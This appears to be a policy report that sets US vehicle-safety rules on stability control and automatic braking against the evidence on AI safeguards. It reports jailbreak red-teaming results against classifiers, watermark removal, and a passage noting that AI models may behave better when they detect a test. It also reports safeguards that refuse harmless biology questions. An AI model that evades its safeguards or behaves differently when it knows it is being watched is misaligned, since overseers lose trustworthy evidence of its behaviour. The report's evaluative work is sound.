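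A car must also have a light that warns of a fault in the ESC system and stays on as long as the fault lasts. Drivers rarely need ESC, so without a warning they might not discover that it had failed until the car began to slide. Some systems can check themselves only when the car is moving, so NHTSA added a short drive with turns to its test of the warning light.

### The pledge on automatic braking

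The twenty carmakers that made the 2016 pledge to NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) accounted for more than 99 percent of the US light-vehicle market. Each promised to fit AEB to at least 95 percent of its vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and to at least 95 percent of those rated at up to 10,000 pounds by 2026.

On December 2, 2026, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that the carmakers had met the last of these goals. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Ram, was the last to finish, having fitted AEB to every vehicle between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds that it built in the year to August 2026. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had finished earlier, and the other fifteen companies sell no vehicles in that weight class in the United States.

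The carmakers kept their promise, but they had promised only modest performance. The pledge used two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour. A system passed if it slowed the car by at least 10 miles per hour in one test, or by at least 5 in both. A car in the faster test could therefore hit the target at 15 miles per hour and still pass.

Even that much braking is useful at low speed. The energy of a crash depends on the square of the speed, so a car that slows from 25 to 15 miles per hour keeps only 36 percent of its energy, while one that slows from 60 to 50 keeps 69 percent. IIHS notes that many current systems do far better than the pledge required, partly because it has replaced its original test with a faster one that also uses motorcycle and semitrailer targets.

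### What the 2024 rule demands

Congress ordered a rule on AEB in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as FMVSS No. 127. Like the ESC standard, it requires equipment and sets track tests, but the car must pass those tests without touching the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 95 percent | All new light vehicles |
| Highest test speed | 25 mph | 62 mph if the driver also brakes, 50 mph if not |
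| Result required | Slow down by 5 or 10 mph | No contact |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Avoid them in daylight and in the dark |
| Needless braking | No test | Two tests |

The tests for needless braking serve the same purpose as the responsiveness criterion for ESC. Without them, a car that braked hard for every shadow and manhole cover could pass. NHTSA included tests in darkness because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. In 2019, vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians, while rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people.

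Higher speeds make the task much harder. As with the truck brakes, stopping from speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). If the car ahead is stationary, the brakes must therefore come on at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds before the collision would otherwise happen. The following figures assume hard braking on dry pavement, at 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity, and ignore the time the brakes take to build up force.

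| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time before collision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 feet | 0.6 seconds |
| 50 mph | 93 feet | 1.3 seconds |
| 62 mph | 143 feet | 1.6 seconds |

At 25 miles per hour, an automatic braking system can wait until a crash is almost certain before it brakes. At 50, it has to recognise the obstacle from four times as far away and start braking twice as early, when an attentive driver might still be about to steer around it. Braking early enough to avoid every crash therefore makes needless braking more likely.

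NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. That is just under $1 million per life saved, without counting the injuries prevented, and is good value compared with earlier rules. The cost was low partly because carmakers were already putting some form of AEB in nearly every vehicle. Carmakers argued in their petitions that NHTSA had not fully considered the cost of complying, but NHTSA rejected this.

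There is strong field evidence that the AEB systems already in use prevent crashes. NHTSA cites IIHS estimates that AEB reduces crashes into the rear of another vehicle by 50 percent, and that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. But the IIHS pedestrian study found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, or where the speed limit was 50 miles per hour or more. The estimates justify requiring ordinary AEB, but they can't show how many crashes a system built to the new standard would prevent, because hardly any such systems were on the road.

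The main difference from ESC is that NHTSA had to project the benefit of a level of AEB performance that most cars did not yet have. It had measured the benefit of ESC in cars whose systems nearly all met the standard it was about to set.

### Whether cars can pass

In June 2024 several manufacturers and the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In its reply that November, NHTSA (2024) acknowledged that it was technology-forcing but maintained that it was practicable.

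NHTSA and the alliance drew opposite conclusions from much the same test results. No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research met all the requirements, but in its tests of 2023 models, one vehicle avoided contact with the car ahead at every speed and in every scenario. The alliance pointed out that even this vehicle did not succeed on every run of the hardest test. It added that the tested vehicles had been built only to the level of the 2016 pledge, so they were poor evidence that carmakers could meet a much higher level.

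NHTSA thought that fact supported its own case. If a car not designed for the standard could do so well, carmakers ought to be able to meet it with five years' notice. The car also cost less than the average new vehicle, so the necessary equipment could not be very expensive. And the technology was improving quickly. In IIHS tests at 43.5 miles per hour, the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle on every run rose from 10 percent for 2023 models to 56 percent for 2024 models.

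NHTSA's evidence showed that the standard was physically achievable at a reasonable price. It was much weaker on whether manufacturers could meet the standard consistently across all their models. Each company has to certify that every vehicle it sells complies, so a system that usually stops in time is not sufficient. The 43.5-mile-per-hour tests also provided little evidence about performance at the highest speeds in the rule.

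Carmakers asked for some tolerance, such as passing a vehicle that avoided contact on five runs out of seven. Suppose a system avoids contact 95 percent of the time, runs are independent, and NHTSA tests the car in 20 conditions. If the car must avoid contact on a single run in each condition, its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If it needs at least five successes in seven runs per condition, the chance is about 93 percent. To have the same chance under the single-run rule, the system would have to avoid contact on about 99.6 percent of runs.

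NHTSA refused, and it also refused to allow contact at speeds up to 6.2 miles per hour. It held that avoiding contact altogether was practicable and necessary for safety. A strict rule has an advantage here, since drivers on the road get only one chance. But it also forces manufacturers to build in a margin, and the easiest way to do that is to brake earlier.

The alliance cited NHTSA's measurements of three vehicles at speeds of 10 to 25 miles per hour, in which the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. If the same variation occurred at 50 miles per hour, a car would travel another 11 feet before braking. Under the assumptions in the table above, a car that otherwise had just enough room to stop would then hit the vehicle ahead at about 17 miles per hour. NHTSA answered that manufacturers control the variation between their own vehicles, and that the rule lets them decide when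 the brakes engage.

The petitions also raised a problem like the one with understeer. AEB must operate at speeds up to 90 miles per hour for vehicles and 45 for pedestrians whenever a collision is "imminent", but the tests stop at 62 miles per hour. Carmakers wanted definitions of "operate" and "imminent". NHTSA declined, saying that the definition of AEB already covered how a system operates and that "imminent" had its ordinary meaning. It did remove "imminent" from the track test, where the only criterion is whether the car touches the target.

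Unlike the ESC standard, the AEB standard does not let manufacturers provide a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, although it allows the system to switch itself off in certain situations. Carmakers asked for a manual switch, and NHTSA refused that too. Needless braking is therefore a more serious problem, because an annoyed driver can't simply turn the system off.

NHTSA did correct one outright mistake in the test where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. For very narrow vehicles, the permitted tolerances could make the test harder than the agency had intended. NHTSA also specified where to place the microphone that checks the warning sound.

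### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the November 2024 reply disastrous. He predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article for the law firm Nelson Mullins (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On January 17, 2025, the alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule.

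Three days later the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect. NHTSA (2025) moved the effective date of the November amendments to March 20, 2025, but left the 2029 deadline for carmakers in place. In February the government asked the court to put the case on hold while it reviewed the rule, and the alliance did not object. When Harris and colleagues described the case in April 2026, it was still on hold, so no court had ruled on whether the standard was practicable.

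On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on needless braking and the dangers of braking that the driver does not expect. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until NHTSA issues a final rule.

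Safety groups objected the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) called the delay unnecessary. Chase is president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, health and safety groups and insurers. She pointed out that the rule had given carmakers more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars already had some form of AEB. She also found it odd that the Department of Transportation was giving ordinary cars more time while hurrying to allow driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

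AEB was nearly universal by 2026, but the performance the rule requires was not yet mature. The 90 percent figure does not rebut NHTSA's argument, because it includes systems that meet only the pledge, and only one vehicle in the 2023 research came close to meeting all of the rule's requirements. Driverless cars are not a close comparison, since they can carry far more expensive sensors than an ordinary family car.

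Chase's argument about the time available is stronger. Carmakers still have almost three years, and performance improved rapidly between the 2023 and 2024 models. NHTSA's announcement doesn't say how often the 2025 models failed or by how much, so it is hard to judge whether carmakers need two more years. If each model year built to the standard would save about 362 lives over its time on the road, exempting two model years could lead to roughly 700 more deaths. The number would be lower if carmakers improved their systems before the deadline anyway.

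NHTSA can delay only the parts of a standard that carmakers may not meet in time, rather than the whole standard. In the ESC rule, it postponed only the symbols and controls that were not ready and required the rest on time. Its first AEB proposal, in 2023, would also have given carmakers an extra year for some of the pedestrian tests. The agency could keep the 2029 deadline for tests at lower speeds and in daylight, where many cars already avoid the target, and give carmakers until 2031 for the fastest tests and those in the dark.

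## Measuring whether AI safeguards work

When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required electronic stability control (ESC), the agency could already compare crashes of cars with and without ESC. AI safeguards have no comparable record. Developers and outside testers have instead measured how the safeguards perform in tests, some of which are harsher than any a carmaker faces.

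The history of ESC suggests ranking this evidence by level. The lowest level is laboratory tests, such as the driving-simulator trials in Iowa, in which researchers choose the hazards beforehand. The highest is field evidence that a device reduces harm in ordinary use. AI safeguards need a level in between, tests against adaptive attackers, because some users want the safeguards to fail. In these tests, people study the safeguard and keep changing their approach until something works or they give up.

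### Classifier safeguards against paid attackers

The most detailed results concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen users' requests to a model and its answers. In a laboratory test reported in January 2025, Anthropic used jailbreak attempts that it had kept out of the classifiers' training data. With the Claude model alone, 86 percent of them got through. Adding the classifiers cut that to less than 5 percent, a reduction of at least 94 percent. This is larger than any estimate of ESC's effect on crashes, but the test used a fixed collection of attacks, and a real attacker whose first attempt fails can try something else.

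Anthropic had also tested an earlier prototype against attackers who could adapt their methods. It invited 405 people, some of them experienced testers, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguard on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The attackers had to obtain answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One reported attack appeared to succeed, but only because Anthropic had made an error in installing the classifier, which is a good reason to test the finished product as well as its parts.

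These two results come from different systems, because the prototype that withstood human attacks also refused many harmless requests, and the more usable version was given only the automated test. In January 2026, Anthropic reported human attacks on four later systems. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

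| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per thousand attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by paid attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | None |

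The production version did best, with one high-risk jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. But one jailbreak is too few for a reliable comparison. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments during the series. The improvement is probably real, but luck could explain a good part of it.

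Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the two-stage version, but expert testers outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent normally, but 32 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. Someone without training would struggle to notice the mistakes, which makes the help less useful. But the gap between the two attacks worried Anthropic because it suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

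### What outside testers found

Anthropic ran those tests on its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks the safeguards of several developers. It reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined, but that the work has become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the protections against biological misuse in one leading model, and more than 7 hours to defeat those in another released six months later.

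The hours an expert needs to get past a safeguard are a reasonable measure of its strength, since nobody expects it to be perfect. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled attack with tools. But the hours do not directly measure harm. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert, and it cautions that getting an answer from a model does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

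Protection also varies widely by subject and product. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that safeguards took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He said open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break. More capable models were not much safer, and general ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into defence.

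AI defences have improved, but testers can still get past them. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That spring its team got hacking advice out of the newest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak, possibly the same one, that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

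The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures how well AI models resist jailbreaks by calculating what an attacker would have to spend to find one. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks against four models, looking for a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

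This is the closest AI equivalent to NHTSA's track tests because every product faced the same conditions. The prices are for an attacker who makes little effort and uses FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives less favorable results from an outside check on biological risks. The model answered 99 percent of safe questions correctly but refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. The low refusal rate may be because SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about which questions are dangerous. Even a safeguard that is very hard to break can let through questions that its developer never meant to block.

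Comparisons between a developer's old and new models need particular care. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, says the attacks in its fixed jailbreak tests came from AI models told to defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to look weak. Astra might also have scored well because it had learned the test. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the attacks from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training.

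The best classifier safeguards have therefore reached the second rung. They delay adaptive attackers for hours or days, but not indefinitely. There is less evidence that they reduce harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, names the limited evidence on how safeguards perform in real use as a key challenge for policymakers. A late-2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had also called the overall effectiveness of safeguards uncertain.

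### Provenance marks

Two rates describe how well a watermark detector works: the share of marked items it recognises and the share of unmarked items it wrongly flags. Improving one usually worsens the other, and editing makes it harder to keep both good. Bengio and colleagues explain that a watermark in text is usually a slight bias in word choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves and the AI model takes 70 percent of its words from the first half. A human writer, who does not know the rule, takes about 50 percent. The detector flags any 200-word text that has at least 129 words from the first half.

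| Invented example, 200 words | Average number from the first half | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 100 | 0.003% |
| Watermarked text | 140 | 96% |
| Watermarked text with half the words replaced | 120 | About 10% |

This detector is excellent on unedited text but misses nine in ten heavily edited texts. A lower threshold would catch more of the edited texts but would also wrongly flag more human writing. Even at the tiny false-alarm rate in the table, a service that checked 100 million human texts a day would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. Detection works better on longer texts because the difference between human and watermarked writing is easier to distinguish from chance.

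Bengio and colleagues conclude that people can often remove or alter watermarks, and can also remove or forge the data attached to a file. Software that looks for AI content without relying on a mark has limited success. A mark can still identify the many pictures and texts that nobody tries to disguise, but it is much less useful against a fraudster, who has a reason to remove it.

Even a mark that survives helps only if it changes what people believe. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people believe it less, whether or not it was true. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false.

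Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy. Most people who saw a label believed it, but labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were. People can believe a label and still be persuaded, because an AI-written message can be accurate. A label should matter more for a faked photograph or recording, because whether people should trust it depends on where it came from.

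The evidence that provenance marks work is still of the weakest kind. The marks work on unaltered files in the laboratory but perform poorly when people try to remove them. The labelling experiments measured people's opinions rather than how much fraud the labels prevented.

### Protections for people in crisis and for minors

In the laboratory, researchers usually test how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis by sending it worrying messages and grading its replies. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the least risky questions and never directly answered the riskiest. But none of the three chatbots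 distinguished well among the intermediate risk levels, where a clinician's judgment matters most.

Real conversations are harder for safeguards to handle than single questions, because a person may reveal the danger only gradually. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent usually wasn't clear from any single message, and reports clear gains over earlier models. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, which include self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance.

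OpenAI ran the tests for minors with its protections for minors switched on, so the scores measure how the model treats someone the service has identified as a minor. They do not measure how often the service identifies minors correctly. OpenAI also warns that it chose difficult cases, so the scores do not show how often the model fails in normal use.

Another method comes closer to measuring that. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, had the new model write the last reply again, and graded the new replies with software. It forecast that replies breaking its rules on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent of all replies, while those breaking its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent.

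These rates look tiny partly because most conversations have nothing to do with mental health. If one reply in 200 concerned a mental-health crisis (an invented figure), 0.02 percent of all replies would be 4 percent of the crisis replies. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not adjust it for testing many categories at once, so one of the two changes may be due to chance.

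These forecasts fall short of field evidence because they estimate what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the person who reads it. The equivalent for ESC would be counting how often the system brakes a wheel without counting crashes. A user who receives a crisis line number may call it, ignore it or switch to a chatbot with no such protection. Protections for users in crisis and for minors have good laboratory results and some evidence about chatbot behaviour in real conversations, but no demonstrated effect on harm.

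### Do benchmark results carry over to real use?

Many of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators cannot rely on them at all, and contrasts them with crash tests. Engineers expect a car that protects its occupants at 100 kilometres per hour to protect them at any lower speed, because they know which physical causes matter. For a language model, nobody knows which features of a request determine the answer. The model may pass by relying on accidental patterns in the test questions, so a good score doesn't guarantee that it will handle other questions well, and a regulator who trusts the score may approve an unsafe system.

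Stanovsky and colleagues showed how unstable the scores are by giving 11 models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as formatting. This produced 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for one it varied by 20. When they compared versions of the test in pairs, about a quarter of the pairs typically differed significantly, so chance does not explain the whole spread.

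The experiment is convincing about the models it used, which were all fairly small and downloadable, but it did not test a large commercial model behind a classifier safeguard. It also shows how to improve a benchmark. Testers who know that wording matters can try many wordings, as FAR.AI did with several hundred thousand prompts. This does not fully answer the objection, because no number of prompts covers everything users will type.

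Car safety tests have not always predicted results on the road, so the comparison with cars is weaker than it looks. Antilock brakes (ABS) passed their track tests but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. The physics behind those tests was sound, but it did not cover how drivers would use the brakes. The first airbags are an even more direct counterexample. They protected an adult dummy in a crash at 30 miles per hour but killed children in crashes at much lower speeds.

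NHTSA was right to trust electronic stability control (ESC) because the agency had crash counts as well as a theory. Harm from AI could be counted without a theory of how language models work, just as crashes can be counted without knowing why each driver lost control. The lack of such a theory is a reason to demand field evidence, but it doesn't prove that AI safeguards can never meet a standard.

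A theory matters more when a regulator has to apply old evidence to new products. ESC worked about as well in ordinary cars as in the expensive ones studied first, as expected, because the same physics governs how all tyres grip the road. Nobody can be as confident that a safeguard tested on one AI model will work on its successor.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this mistake from aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues consider benchmarks necessary but insufficient, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification.

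There is some evidence that a test can predict a model's behaviour in real use without a theory, provided that the test closely resembles real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts made by replaying past conversations against what OpenAI's models did after release. According to a post of the same title about the study, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 got the direction of change right 92 percent of the time for kinds of bad behaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts got it right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

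The study supports Stanovsky and colleagues on ordinary benchmarks but contradicts their wider claim that testing before release cannot predict behaviour afterwards. However, the 92 percent figure covers only fairly large changes, and OpenAI was testing its own models. Replayed conversations also cannot reveal an attack that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a supplement to the company's targeted tests and attacks by experts.

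Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues note that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so may behave better when it detects a test. Makers of diesel engines misled regulators in a similar way, but deliberately, in the 1990s. According to the post on the replay study, real conversations look much less like tests to the model than ordinary test prompts do.

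### Why the ESC method is hard to repeat

AI-assisted weapons attacks are too rare for a regulator to judge a safeguard by comparing harm before and after it is introduced, as Dang did for ESC with hundreds of fatal crashes in each group. Suppose that AI would contribute to an average of two serious attacks a year without classifiers, and that classifiers prevent half of them. The chance of a year with no attacks would then be 14 percent without classifiers and 37 percent with them. A regulator could learn almost nothing from one year without attacks, and even ten years of data would leave a good deal of doubt.

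Harm to chatbot users and harm from faked pictures are much more common, but outsiders cannot count them reliably either. Interpreting a count of incidents also requires knowing how many people used the product and for what. Developers have those figures but differ widely in what they publish. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, points out that companies may have little incentive to give outsiders the access such studies need. Some measurements would also require data from several companies, since an image made with one company's tool may circulate on another's platform.

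Dang could also isolate the device's effect by comparing each car model with its own earlier version, and Kahane dropped models that had gained another safety feature at the same time. With AI, that rule would exclude nearly every product, because developers usually change the model, its training and its safeguards in the same release. Even Anthropic's comparison of classifiers put different Claude models behind the 2025 design and its successor, though Anthropic doubts that this mattered much.

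When several safeguards work at once, evaluators can easily credit the wrong one. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes tests of AI biology assistants in which two added safeguards seemed to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones well. When the researchers separated the layers' effects, the model provider's own blocking accounted for 55.3 points of the measured effect, and the two added safeguards accounted for −4.3 and 0 points. A rule requiring the added safeguards based on the first result would have brought no measured benefit.

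Attackers create two further difficulties. They learn, so an estimate of a safeguard's effect can go out of date, whereas the estimated effect of ESC on cars' fatal crashes held steady. They can also switch models. FAR.AI expects that someone refused by one model will try several others, so a company might record a sharp fall in misuse of its own model while total misuse across all models stayed the same. ESC does not have this problem, because a crash it prevents does not happen to another car instead.

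### Studies that could produce field evidence

For safeguards that affect many users, a company could avoid most of these obstacles by running a randomized trial. It would keep the model the same, switch the new safeguard on for a random half of its users, and compare outcomes in the two groups. Because the split is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, including in how much they use the product.

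If 3 in 10,000 users suffered some serious harm during the study without the safeguard, and the safeguard reduced this by a fifth, the company would need about 1.2 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could run a trial of that size, which no carmaker could have done before the ESC rule.

Google has already run a randomized trial of an AI safeguard with real users. *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024) compares users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini chatbot answers, some watermarked and some not, and reports no significant difference. The trial tested only whether the watermark made the answers worse, but the same design could be used to test whether it prevents deception.

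If a crisis protection probably works, withholding it from half of users would be hard to defend. A staggered rollout largely avoids this problem, because everyone gets the protection within a few months and only the order is random. Companies often release features gradually already. Learning what happened to people after they closed the chat is harder. Follow-up surveys would miss the people who were harmed most, and linking accounts to medical records would require consent and strict privacy rules.

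Where a trial is impossible, companies could pool their incident reports and adapt Dang's use of control crashes. The controls would be incidents of a kind that the new safeguard does not cover, and their number would stand in for the unknown amount of use. The following numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Control incidents | 200 | 300 |
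| Incidents the safeguard should prevent | 60 | 45 |

The estimated effect is 1 − (45/300) ÷ (60/200), or 50 percent. This estimate can again be wrong because people adapt. If 50 of the 300 later control incidents came from users who switched to a different kind of misuse after the safeguard stopped them, the true figure is 1 − (45/250) ÷ (60/200), or 40 percent. A better control would be a type of incident that these users could not easily switch to. Reports from several companies would also show whether the misuse had moved to a competitor.

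The *Position* paper suggests tracing images in circulation back to the models that made them. If one model's images became rarer after it gained a safeguard, while images from similar models did not, that would be field evidence that the safeguard works. Bengio and colleagues describe techniques for identifying which model produced an output, but people can defeat these techniques by modifying the model.

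None of these designs works for weapons, where the harm is too rare to measure. A company can at least check the safeguard on its live product. In December 2025 Anthropic ran its production classifier on a month of real traffic, and the classifier flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Reviewers could estimate how many of those were dangerous by reading a sample. Finding the dangerous requests that the classifier missed is harder. If one in every million unflagged requests were dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 3 million to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. It would be more practical for testers to make dangerous requests through ordinary accounts, unannounced and at random times, and record how many succeed. This would still be a test against attackers, but on the product that the public uses.

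## What AI safeguards cost and how widely they are used

Carmakers had to buy sensors and other parts to add electronic stability control (ESC). An AI safeguard needs no new parts, but the developer pays for extra computing on every request and for the staff who build and test the safeguard. The safeguard also burdens users because it blocks some harmless requests and can delay a model or weaken it for people with a legitimate need.

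### The falling cost of computing

The first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic described in January 2025, added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, the company had cut the increase to about 1 percent. The following table covers the four systems tested by paid attackers, with the computing required by the 2025 design set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | Share of real requests refused |
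|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the question and answer together made the safeguard harder to fool but raised its cost by half, because checking the answers required a larger model. In the two-stage version, a cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10 percent of them to a second classifier that costs three times as much. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units, and the cheap classifier accounts for more than three quarters of it.

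The production version replaces the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. For one mid-sized model, Anthropic calculates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe therefore adds almost no computation, and it passes on only 5.5 percent of exchanges for further checking. Average computation falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the two-stage figure, which matches the saving Anthropic reports.

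The 1 percent figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The same classifier would add a higher percentage to the cost of running a smaller model. A probe also needs access to the main model's internal workings, so a company that rents another developer's model can't add one itself.

### How many harmless requests a narrow safeguard blocks

The January 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The production version refused 0.05 percent of requests, which Anthropic describes as an 87 percent drop. But Anthropic's later implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent, so much of the drop probably came from adjusting the threshold and measuring different traffic. The production version refused slightly more than the two-stage version, but it protected better and cost less.

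If the classifier blocked 0.05 percent of requests, a provider that handled a billion requests a day would block 500,000 of them. Some of those would be dangerous, so fewer than 500,000 would be false refusals. The burden on most users would still be small, because the classifier screens only for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of blocking whole subjects

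On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader safeguards. The company considered the model's hacking and biology skills so dangerous that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions might no longer be enough. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The service told users about each switch, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

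Outside testers found much higher rates in the affected subjects. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the switch to Opus 4.8 occurred on about 8 percent of tasks in one general test and about 35 percent in a test of long, difficult tasks. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions from 93 to 56 percent.

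An informal test by seconds0.pages.dev put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to Fable 5. The model's safeguard blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall block rate of 36 percent depends on which subjects were chosen, so it doesn't indicate how often the safeguard blocks requests in ordinary use. But the results by subject show how a safeguard could affect few sessions overall and still make the model nearly useless to a biologist.

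Anthropic accepted these false refusals because, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026, an update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

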